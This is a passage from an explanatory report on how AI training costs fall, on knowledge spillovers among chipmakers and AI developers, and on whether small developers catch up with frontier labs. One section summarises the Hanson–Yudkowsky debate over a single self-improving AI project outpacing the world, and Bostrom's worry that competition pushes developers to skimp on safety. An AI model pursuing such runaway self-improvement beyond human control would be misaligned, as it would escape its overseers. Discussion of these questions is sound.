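Here s is the company's market share, and 1.8 means that a 1% cut in price raises demand by 1.8%. "Cost" is what one more chip costs to make, minus the future savings from what the company learns by making it. A company with 18% of the market would have a cost 10% below the price.

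They then estimated θ separately for other companies in the same country, where it averaged 0.28, and for foreign companies, where it averaged 0.32. A company therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, whether the rival was domestic or foreign. The learning rate averaged 20%, and Japanese companies learned no faster than others. These results contradicted a popular account that Japan's chipmakers shared know-how with each other but kept it from Americans.

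Even with a θ of about 0.3, a typical company got more of its effective experience from other companies than from its own factories, because the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company.

Irwin and Klenow conclude that companies still had a good incentive to produce, since most of the learning from each extra chip stayed with the company that made it. That is true in comparison with any single rival, but an average of 18 companies made each type of chip. If they had all been the same size, the other 17 together would have gained about five times as much experience from each extra chip as the company that made it.

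These estimates of θ are less reliable than the learning rates. Irwin and Klenow's more demanding method gave very imprecise estimates of spillovers. For one generation, it implied that a company learned more than twice as much from a rival's chip as from its own, with a standard error larger than the estimate. The averages of 0.28 and 0.32 come from a simpler method that may overstate spillovers. In all eight product lines (one generation had two versions), the simpler method rejected the hypothesis that companies learn only from their own production. In six, it also rejected complete sharing.

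They also couldn't tell how the know-how spread. Engineers changed jobs, companies licensed designs and invested in each other's countries, and some ran joint ventures, any of which could have spread it. Spillovers seemed no stronger between joint-venture partners than between other companies, but the data were too imprecise to be sure. If companies paid for the know-how they received, it wasn't a free benefit. Because know-how crossed borders so easily, a government that subsidised its own chipmakers was partly helping foreign ones.

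Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found much the same for EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. Spillovers were significant, but companies still learned mostly from their own production, and it made little difference whether rivals were domestic or foreign. Gruber also found that learning carried over pervasively from one generation of chips to the next, whereas Irwin and Klenow found only weak carryover, in two generations out of seven. Carryover could matter even more in AI, because developers replace their models so often. If little carried over, they would have to keep relearning the same things.

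Some know-how may be hard to share even when people want to share it. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), part of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the site and is lost when the process moves. The same article attributes the learning curve to deliberate efforts to raise yields, not to volume alone. Thompson's literature review, *Learning by Doing* (2010), concludes that long periods of productivity growth usually involve something other than passive learning. Giving more companies the chance to produce may therefore achieve little unless they also work at improving.

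Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found that spillovers between American shipyards in the Second World War may have raised productivity more than each yard's own experience did. The benefit that one yard's work gave the others, measured by Spence's version of θ, was small, but a yard can learn a little from each of many others and still learn a lot in total. Thornton and Thompson see this as good news, because sharing contributed a lot while leaving the yards' incentives largely intact.

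### Collective invention

Companies sometimes share know-how on purpose. The economic historian Robert Allen called this "collective invention" in a 1983 article about ironmakers in Cleveland, north-east England. From the 1850s to the 1870s, these companies told each other how their new blast furnaces were built and how well they worked. Each company that built a furnace could make it a little taller or hotter than the last successful one. Over about two decades, the usual height rose from 50 to 80 feet and the temperature of the blast from 600 to 1,400 °F, which saved a lot of fuel. No company had to pay for a research programme, because it was going to build the furnaces anyway.

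Alessandro Nuvolari described a similar case in 2004. Cornwall's mines needed steam engines to pump out water, and had to bring in coal by sea. James Watt's patent restricted other engineers until it expired in 1800. From 1811 a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, listed the design and fuel efficiency of engines across the county, so engineers could see which designs worked best. By the early 1840s the average engine in the reports did more than twice as much work per bushel of coal.

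Neither history includes a comparable district that kept its designs secret, so some of the improvement might have happened without sharing. Historians are also more likely to write about sharing that worked. The mine owners had unusually good reasons to share because they sold metal, not engines, and many investors held shares in several mines. An AI developer that publishes a cheaper training method gives it to companies competing for the same customers.

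### Contests with and without sharing

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) randomly assigned 733 programmers and scientists to three groups and gave them two weeks to write a program to identify the gene segments making up DNA sequences. The problem came from Harvard Medical School, and a computer scored each entry for accuracy and speed.

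In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In another, the whole group could see every entry immediately. The third group worked in secret for the first week and shared everything in the second. Each group had $1,000 a week in prize money. When code was shared, half of that money went to people whose earlier code the winners had used.

| | No sharing | Sharing in the second week | Sharing throughout |
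|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who entered | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Entries | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Top final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing discouraged people from taking part but led to a much better program. Participants reported working 10 hours on average with sharing throughout and 14.1 hours without it. If the 60% who answered that question were typical, the sharing group achieved the higher score in about half the total hours, roughly 330 compared with 650. Thirty of its 33 participants looked at other people's code, opening 34 entries each on average.

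They also settled on a few good approaches sooner. They tried fewer approaches partly because they submitted fewer entries, but their entries were also more concentrated on particular approaches, and every one used an approach from the better half of those tried in the whole experiment. This is efficient if the best approach has already been found, but otherwise a group that shares everything may spend its time perfecting a mediocre idea.

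The experiment compared only one group under each rule, so chance could explain part of the difference. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that sharing generally gives better results. They are more confident that sharing makes it easier to reuse work but weakens the incentive to do the work in the first place.

Larger contests show how people improve on shared work. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 week-long contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Contestants could see and copy any scored entry, except during an opening period in the later contests. The prizes were trivial, such as a T-shirt, so people competed mainly for reputation.

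On average, the best program in a contest scored 40 times better than the first one. Copying was the norm. Half of all entries were nearly identical to the leading entry of the time, and only 3.8% consisted mostly of new code. About 6% of entries took the lead. Among these, small changes to the previous leader outnumbered radically different programs by 16 to 1, but the radical ones improved the score by 11 times as much on average. Multiplying the number of each type by its average gain suggests that small changes produced about 60% of the total improvement. This estimate is rough because the size of the gains varied enormously.

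A typical entry borrowed directly from about three others. Because those had also borrowed, a successful entry contained code from 19 people on average. As in the experiment, the variety of code shrank as everyone copied the leader, and people could neglect promising new ideas that didn't win immediately. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) later found in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* that most progress came from people who switched between copying and inventing. None of the contests kept code secret throughout, so they can't show how much slower progress would have been without sharing.

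Lowering the cost of an existing AI capability is a lot like these contests because the goal is known, scores are easy to compare, and many small savings add up. Sharing seems more likely to help with cutting costs than with finding a new capability, where developers may do better to pursue different ideas. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a contestant could test a copied idea for almost nothing, while an AI developer may have to pay for a large training run.

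### Sharing and competition in AI

Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell more slowly among open-weight models than among closed ones, the opposite of what one might expect if sharing lowered costs. They attribute the gap to shrinking profit margins on closed models. Closed developers could also have found savings that open ones didn't know about. However, the uncertainty intervals overlap considerably, so the gap may not be real.

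Comparing open and closed models can't show how much sharing helps, because closed developers also read open developers' papers. If openness helped everyone equally, open and closed models would get cheaper at the same rate. Openness can also lower prices without lowering anyone's costs. In November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the cheap and mid-priced part of the frontier on GPQA Diamond, while closed models had most of the top scores. A closed developer selling a mid-range model therefore had to compete with companies that could host an equally good open model without paying to develop it.

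Some people argue that the limits the United States began placing on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 have unintentionally encouraged sharing. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with the limits. Its engineers wrote code to reduce the time chips sat idle while data moved between them, and published a detailed account of their methods. The argument is that scarce chips made efficient methods more valuable to Chinese companies, and openness helped those companies win users abroad who might not otherwise have trusted them.

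The argument is plausible but easy to overstate. American developers also want efficient methods, since they can use any compute they save to train a bigger model. One of DeepSeek's main savings came from a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the model. Google researchers had published a modern version of that idea in 2017, long before the chip controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, but nobody knows what his engineers would have done with more chips.

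Customers' data may be the most important kind of experience that developers keep to themselves. A company with many users can see where its model fails and, where its terms allow, train the next one on their conversations. In a 2020 article for *Harvard Business Review*, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue that such learning protects a company from competition only if extra data stays valuable for a long time and competitors can't get similar data elsewhere or easily copy the resulting improvements. A smart thermostat can learn its owner's habits in a few days, so its maker gains little from having data on millions of customers. A driver-assistance system keeps learning from rare situations on the road, so more data remains useful for much longer.

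Chatbots probably resemble the thermostat on ordinary questions and the driver-assistance system on unusual ones. But a rival can use distillation to copy the improvements a company gets from customer conversations, without seeing those conversations. The short lags in test scores suggest that the companies with the most users aren't pulling steadily ahead, as they should be if customer data gave a decisive advantage. However, the lags are longer on private tests, and test scores could miss an advantage in everyday work.

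No clean natural experiment shows whether sharing know-how has made AI costs fall faster. Such an experiment would need similar groups of developers, some with access to others' know-how and some without, but nearly all AI developers have access to the same papers and open models. Comparing costs over time doesn't isolate the effect of sharing either, because compute and staff were increasing rapidly too. In addition, one kind of sharing declined as another grew, since the leading developers became more secretive after 2022 while open-weight models got much better.

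### Many developers or one project?

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world combined.

Hanson thought this very unlikely. In his view, a capable mind consists mostly of a huge amount of accumulated content, not a single powerful idea. No project could produce all that content alone, so projects that shared or traded parts with others would outgrow those that worked alone. He also pointed out that farming and industry each greatly sped up economic growth, but other people copied the pioneers, who never came to own the whole economy.

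Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights about how minds work to matter more than accumulated content. He doubted that AI systems with different designs could exchange much of what they had learned. Most importantly, he argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. Earlier innovators had no such advantage. Farming, for example, didn't make farmers' brains better at inventing. Progress inside one project could then be much faster than the exchange of ideas between projects.

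In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, supported his view. It used a fairly simple design and no records of human games, and within three days of training it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that one board game was a poor guide to general intelligence. Later events were more favourable to Hanson, as DeepMind published its method and within about a year Facebook and a group of volunteers had both built strong open programs based on it.

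The history of language models since then partly supports both positions. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about design, because developers get most abilities by training one general architecture on a lot of data and rarely assemble a model from parts bought from rivals. But Hanson was right that know-how would spread. Distillation even transfers learned content between models with different designs, which Yudkowsky had expected to be very difficult. Know-how also spread in chipmaking. Companies learned more from each unit they made than from each unit made by others, but they got most of their experience from others' production.

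This evidence is much less informative about an AI that does most of the research itself, which is the case Yudkowsky cares about. The faster the leader gains experience, the more a given delay in sharing know-how matters. Suppose a follower learns everything the leader knew six months ago, and the learning rate is 20%. If the leader's experience grows fivefold a year, the follower's costs are 30% higher than the leader's. If it grows a hundredfold a year, they are more than twice as high, even though the delay is still six months. The hundredfold figure is invented, and AI agents haven't shown returns to research anywhere near large enough to make it likely.

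### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017) whether it would be good for AI developers to share more. He thought the answer depended on what they shared and when. A developer can be open about its source code, scientific results, data, safety methods, capabilities or goals.

Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run. Once a method exists, society gains most if everyone can use it freely. Sharing methods may weaken the incentive to invent new ones, but he thought it would probably still speed up AI research overall. Companies often have other reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers who want recognition for their work.

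Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment fits this view quite well, since sharing reduced effort but still produced the best program. It is a limited guide to AI, though, because the organisers paid people whose code others reused, and AI developers have no such arrangement. A company whose methods or model outputs help a rival usually gets nothing for it, so sharing could reduce effort more in AI than it did in the contest. The leading developers' growing secrecy suggests that the incentive to publish was weaker than Bostrom had hoped, at least once their models became valuable products.

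Bostrom was mainly concerned about the longer run. If several developers are close together, a leader that pauses to make its system safe may lose its lead, so each has a reason to take more risk. Openness would make this worse by narrowing the gaps between developers, though it would also make it harder for one small group to monopolise the benefits. He therefore favoured openness about safety methods and goals, but was much more doubtful about sharing the know-how behind the most advanced systems.

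The first step of that argument has good support, because rivals do catch up faster when they can use a leader's work. But we can't tell from factories or programming contests whether shorter leads make developers less careful. The argument also applies much more strongly to know-how at the frontier than to methods for making last year's capabilities cheaper. These are hard to separate, because a method that halves the cost of training an old model often lets the leader train a better new one for the same money.

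## Do cheaper capabilities close the gap between small and large developers?

Cheaper training lets small developers reproduce capabilities that once took an enormous budget, but it doesn't by itself bring them closer to the frontier. The same savings let the largest developers train better models for what they already spend, and they have been spending more every year. Small developers can still catch up on tasks where extra capability soon stops being useful.

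### The access effect and the performance effect

The simplest model of this comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer invests i dollars in compute. The function f_h gives the number of operations the money buys, and f_a gives the performance p of a model trained with that many operations:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper hardware raises f_h and better methods raise f_a, so performance rises over time at every level of investment.

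One result is the access effect: a fixed capability costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The other result is the performance effect: a fixed budget buys a better model. If larger training runs became cheaper at the same rate, a developer who spent $1,000 in 2021 got a model that would have cost about $200,000 in 2017.

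If a large company, a mid-sized firm and an individual each keep their training budget constant, the company reaches a new capability first, then the firm, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the other two have newer capabilities. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will keep discovering new capabilities first even as old ones spread. If a capability appears abruptly once models reach a certain level, the leader may be its only seller for a while.

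### How long catching up takes

If a leader spends R times as much as a follower and the cost of a fixed capability falls k-fold a year, a follower with a constant budget and equally good methods reaches the leader's present level after

t = ln R / ln k

years. The table uses a low estimate of k, a middling one, and the 20-fold fall that Scher forecast for catch-up progress.

| Follower's budget, as a share of the leader's | Cost falls 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 20-fold |
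|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.8 years |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2.3 years |

For a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget, 6.3 years is probably the better estimate of the wait. The fastest measured cost declines were for capabilities that were new at the time, and costs may not keep falling that fast for several years. The closest real example of a thousandfold fall is GPT-2, whose training cost fell 900-fold in about seven years.

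When the follower reaches the leader's old level, the leader's newest model will have cost a thousand times what the follower spends, even if the leader's budget stays constant. If that budget grows 3.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier training runs, it will be 18 times as large after 2.3 years and 2,600 times as large after 6.3 years. A follower still on its original budget would have 1/18,000 and 1/2,600,000 of the leader's budget at those points, respectively.

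A lag measured in months can make this gap in resources look small. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months on private tests. If each year frontier spending grows 3.5-fold and costs fall 3- to 20-fold, an eight-month lag is equivalent to a 5- to 17-fold difference in budget. That is a large handicap, but far less than a thousandfold. The short lags in the earlier section therefore reflect competition between well-funded developers and are weak evidence about small ones.

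### What the frontier costs

The cost of a frontier training run has grown more slowly than its compute, which has grown fivefold a year, because compute has become cheaper. Developers seldom publish what they spend, so the level of spending is less certain than its growth. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from $100 million in 2023, a frontier run would cost about $4 billion in 2026.

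A rough check is the cost of using the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI, it has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Using that many chips for three months would cost about $8 billion at the $2.50 per chip per hour that *TasteVal* assumed. A single training run does not have to use the whole site for that long, so the two figures are reasonably consistent. Neither includes the cost of staff or failed experiments.

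A frontier run probably costs billions of dollars, so the "small" developer with a thousandth of that budget has several million. Many start-ups can raise that much, but very few organisations can pay for a frontier run. A data centre large enough for a frontier run also takes about two years to build, so a newcomer would have to wait or rent from a company that might be a competitor. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have more than twice the computing power of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

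Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. A $4 billion training budget that grew 3.5-fold a year would pass $233 billion, or 1% of American GDP in 2021, in a little over three years. In 2023, Epoch AI's best guess was that the most expensive run would not cost that much until 2040. If the leaders' budgets level off, a small developer's budget will stop shrinking relative to theirs but will still be only a thousandth as large.

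### What could change the outcome

Leaders lose their advantage if performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves results on that task. Improvements can also stop being useful before performance reaches its technical limit. For example, a device that responds to a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words.

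A leader can also stay ahead commercially after losing its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching to an equally good rival inconvenient for customers. A leader can also use early profits to achieve economies of scale. In a winner-takes-all market, a small developer may therefore match the leader's model and still have few customers.

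In direct contests, a tiny technical advantage can be worth a lot. For example, a slightly faster trading program can take most of the profit from a brief mispricing because the second-fastest program's order arrives too late.

Secret methods also widen the gap. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 but almost none of GPT-4's, and companies such as Google and Amazon design some of their own chips. If private knowledge made the leader's costs fall fourfold a year while everyone else's fell threefold, the leader's cost advantage would grow by a third each year without extra spending.

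The model assumes that developers have only the capabilities they can train themselves, and released weights are the biggest exception. Anyone who downloads them skips the cost of training. A small developer can then spend its whole budget on adapting the weights, though it still depends on a larger developer to pay for the next release.

### Methods that save more in larger runs

In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, everyone gets the same benefit from better methods. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) concluded that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from improvements that save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones.

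They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. No modern component reduced the compute needed by more than a factor of two. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. A newer way of encoding word order gave a factor of 1.44, and different schedules for adjusting the training settings made almost no difference.

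The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for four components gives a 3.55-fold reduction in compute, but using all four together reduced it only 1.33-fold. One likely reason is that an old component can perform worse in a modern network than with the parts it was designed for, which makes its replacement seem more valuable than it is.

Next they compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that were standard for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a Transformer can look directly at any earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove and fitted a power law to the rest:

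LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. On these curves, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold rise in compute. A Transformer with older components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the newer components seem to save about the same share of compute at every size.

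The other scale-dependent improvement corrected an influential 2020 rule that developers should put most of any extra compute into more parameters and relatively little into more data. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after its model, found that parameters and data should grow together. Following the earlier rule did little harm in small runs but wasted significant compute in very large ones. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws, not new experiments, to calculate the saving from this correction.

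They then extrapolated the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else they counted 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two factors account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

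Gundlach and colleagues infer that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. On their curves, using a thousand times as much compute lowers an LSTM's reducible loss by 37% and a Transformer's by 47%, so developers with large compute budgets benefit more from that compute with the newer Transformer design.

But "small" in their comparison means about 10^16 FLOP, which costs about a cent on the hypothetical chip from the section on training costs. The 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $18,000 on the same chip, which many small developers can afford today. They can therefore get most of the savings that notable models got in 2023, though the leaders get more because their runs are much larger.

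### Does compute drive the progress?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress give a rate per year, but Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of this progress may have come from growth in compute, which rose about fourfold a year for notable models. If nobody invented anything after the Transformer but developers trained larger ones every year, each new model would beat an LSTM by a wider margin than the last, and a researcher using LSTMs as the baseline would measure steady progress in algorithms. They extrapolate that models combining a modern Transformer with one later technique gain 63% a year over LSTMs but keep a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

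This bears on the earlier question of whether effort or time makes AI cheaper. If the claim is right, costs won't keep falling at the measured rate unless someone keeps paying for larger runs. But the saving would depend on the size of each run rather than on accumulated experience. It would therefore be closer to an economy of scale than to learning, because a developer that could afford an enormous run would get the full saving on its first attempt.

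The claim also doesn't explain why a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. Switching from an LSTM to a Transformer reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss only once. GPT-2 was already a Transformer in 2019, yet software improvements have cut its training cost nearly fourfold a year since July 2024. Most of the compute-driven progress therefore happens at the frontier, and the savings that matter to a small developer copying an old capability must come from somewhere else.

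The 88% figure is uncertain. The largest experiments used about 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the fitted lines by a factor of more than 10,000 in compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even when the curves are fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent improvements still account for most of the gain across that range. A badly tuned LSTM would be a more serious problem, because researchers have spent far more time learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

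Some of what they left out would strengthen their conclusion. They treat mixture-of-experts designs, like the one DeepSeek used for V3, as a constant twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. The estimate is sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

Better data may help small developers narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares improvements to models between GPT-2 and the open model OLMo-2 with improvements to public datasets over roughly the same period. On what the article calls a naive reading of its result, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Small developers can download those datasets too. Forethought also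 mentions a study in which filtering out poor text helps small runs but stops being worthwhile in large enough ones, whereas scale-dependent improvements usually help more as runs get larger.

The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analyst SemiAnalysis, claims that 18 months of gains at OpenAI, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, came entirely from post-training on one base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published enough to check this. If the claim is true, measuring pre-training alone misses most of the recent progress at a leading company. Forethought expects post-training to work better at larger scales, partly because a model has to succeed sometimes before a developer can reward its successes, but it finds no conclusive evidence.

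### The case for concentration

The best evidence that budgets determine who leads comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of each score came from compute, methods that spread to all developers, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to the model.

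Compute accounted for 77% of the highest-scoring model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress contributed only a factor of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues think no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

Large companies had better methods as well. Every major developer got more performance from a given amount of compute than the average small developer. The advantage ranged from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 60-fold for Microsoft. Some of it may come from distilling larger models, whose compute isn't counted. That would still be an advantage of size if the larger models were private.

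A small developer may also miss the methods it needs because a design that saves a lot in large runs can look worthless in small ones, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. Combined with secrecy and growing budgets, this could keep a leader ahead for as long as it has the money.

The 88% figure probably overstates the importance of compute, though. The top model at the end of the period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Mertens and colleagues found inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. The data also end before most reasoning models appeared.

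### The case for spread

In the same data, small developers look much better when the target score is fixed. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, so the method that needed the least compute came from outside the major companies. Shared methods and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall.

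The theoretical argument goes further. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer whose budget never grows will eventually come close to the frontier, because each increase in compute improves a model less than the one before. They start two developers at $1,000, or about 10^20 FLOP, and use a published scaling law:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

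Hardware gets 1.4 times better each year and algorithms 2.8 times better, for both developers. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. The difference in loss between them is then

ΔL = A · [((2.8 × 1.4)^t · C₀)^(−α) − ((2.8 × 1.4 × 3.6)^t · C₀)^(−α)]

where C₀ is the starting compute, A is 1070 and α is 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference must eventually shrink too.

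| Years | Leader's spending, compared with the follower's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | over 300,000 times | 0.09 |

The leader's advantage peaks after three years, when its model gives the correct next token a probability about 22% higher on average than the follower's does. After ten years the advantage is about 9%, even though the leader is spending hundreds of millions of dollars and the follower is still spending $1,000. Under an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

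The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model. If running costs fall ninefold a year, a user with a constant budget can run a larger model every year until they can afford the best one. But the record-holding models have become more expensive to run, so the best one may stay unaffordable.

The paper's data give mixed support for its predictions. Models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, which fits the prediction for users. To test the prediction for developers, the researchers used parameter counts as a rough substitute for training budgets. They call that result inconclusive, but the gap seems to have stayed the same or grown.

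### Which gap matters?

Models with only a small difference in loss can still differ greatly in what they can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

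The gap between two models can narrow on one measure and widen on another. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If a model has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. The error rates below are invented.

| | Error per step | Success on one step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
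| Small developer, now | 2% | 98% | 34 |
| Leader, now | 1% | 99% | 69 |
| Small developer, later | 0.02% | 99.98% | about 3,500 |
| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.999% | about 69,000 |

The small developer has almost caught up with the leader on single steps, but it has fallen further behind in the length of task its model can complete. That length has grown a hundredfold, yet it has gone from half the leader's to a twentieth.

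Whether the gap closes depends on what customers need. Someone who wants short documents translated will soon find a small developer's model as useful as the leader's, but someone who wants to hand over a project lasting months will pay for the leader's. Chess already has examples of both. An engine on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, which is all that most players could want, but the strongest engine still wins a tournament between engines.

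Fogelson and colleagues warn that the gap can widen for years before it closes, even on a measure with a limit. They assume that some progress in methods and hardware continues to reach everyone. If it does, secrecy delays convergence but does not prevent it.

Customers' needs also affect how much the leading developers can spend. These developers can justify ever larger training runs only if each one brings in enough extra revenue, which is why Fogelson and colleagues regard AI revenue as an especially important measure. If most paid work turns out not to benefit from capability beyond a certain level, that revenue will stop growing with capability, and the gap between large and small developers' budgets may begin to shrink.

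## What have small teams and individuals gained in practice?

Small teams and individuals can now use AI that was at the frontier about a year ago, and they produce much more with it, especially code. Far less of that extra work has become finished software, and there is little sign that the new software has attracted extra users. Small teams that train models have gained mostly by adapting what larger developers release.

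### Building models

A very small budget achieves the most when spent on copying something that already exists. nanochat matches GPT-2 for under $50, and a few hundred dollars of computing can copy much of R1's reasoning into a mid-sized model, if someone else has already paid to develop both models.

Building something original makes most sense for a small team when no large company wants the job. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster has recordings that a larger rival would struggle to get, and its licence keeps them with the communities that supplied them. Krikorian also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone without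 a signal. Once such a model recognises the common diseases reliably, a much larger one would probably add little.

His other example is a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released the weights, data and training code. The consortium used public supercomputers, so it is better evidence of what governments can do than of what small teams can do. Mozilla chose these successes itself, and Krikorian gives no budgets or test scores for them. The examples show that small developers can find useful work away from the frontier, but not how often they succeed.

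Small developers also don't keep all the gains from what they invent, as large companies' use of Muon shows.

### Running models on one graphics card

Someone who only wants to run a model avoids the cost of training but still needs a machine that can hold the model. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) measured how long it takes for the best AI performance to become available on a computer an enthusiast could own. That computer has a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top-of-the-range gaming card that costs under $2,500, about as much as renting an H100 for 1,000 hours at $2.50 an hour.

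Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with open-weight models small enough to run on the card, meaning those with up to 40 billion parameters. It found that the small models matched the performance the best models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was six months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, seven on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and 12 on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which.

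The 12-month figure may be more accurate for everyday use. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, and tuning a model to strangers' preferences is probably harder than tuning it to exam questions. A model on a home computer may also do slightly worse than its published scores because of limited memory. The card has 32 GB, but 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 80 GB, so a model of that size fits only after compression to about 6 bits per parameter, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

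A more recent comparison suggests that models that run on small machines are still well behind. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points below the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. The best model that could run on a single server was ten points below the top, and the best on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. Points don't convert neatly into months, but requiring a small machine sacrifices much more capability than requiring open weights alone.

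Owning the card rarely saves money either. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's 2026 price, $2,500 buys about 700 million tokens. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the card would have to run nonstop for more than five months to produce as many, and they would come from a much smaller model. The better reasons to own one are privacy and independence from a supplier. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, which would not have affected someone running a model at home.

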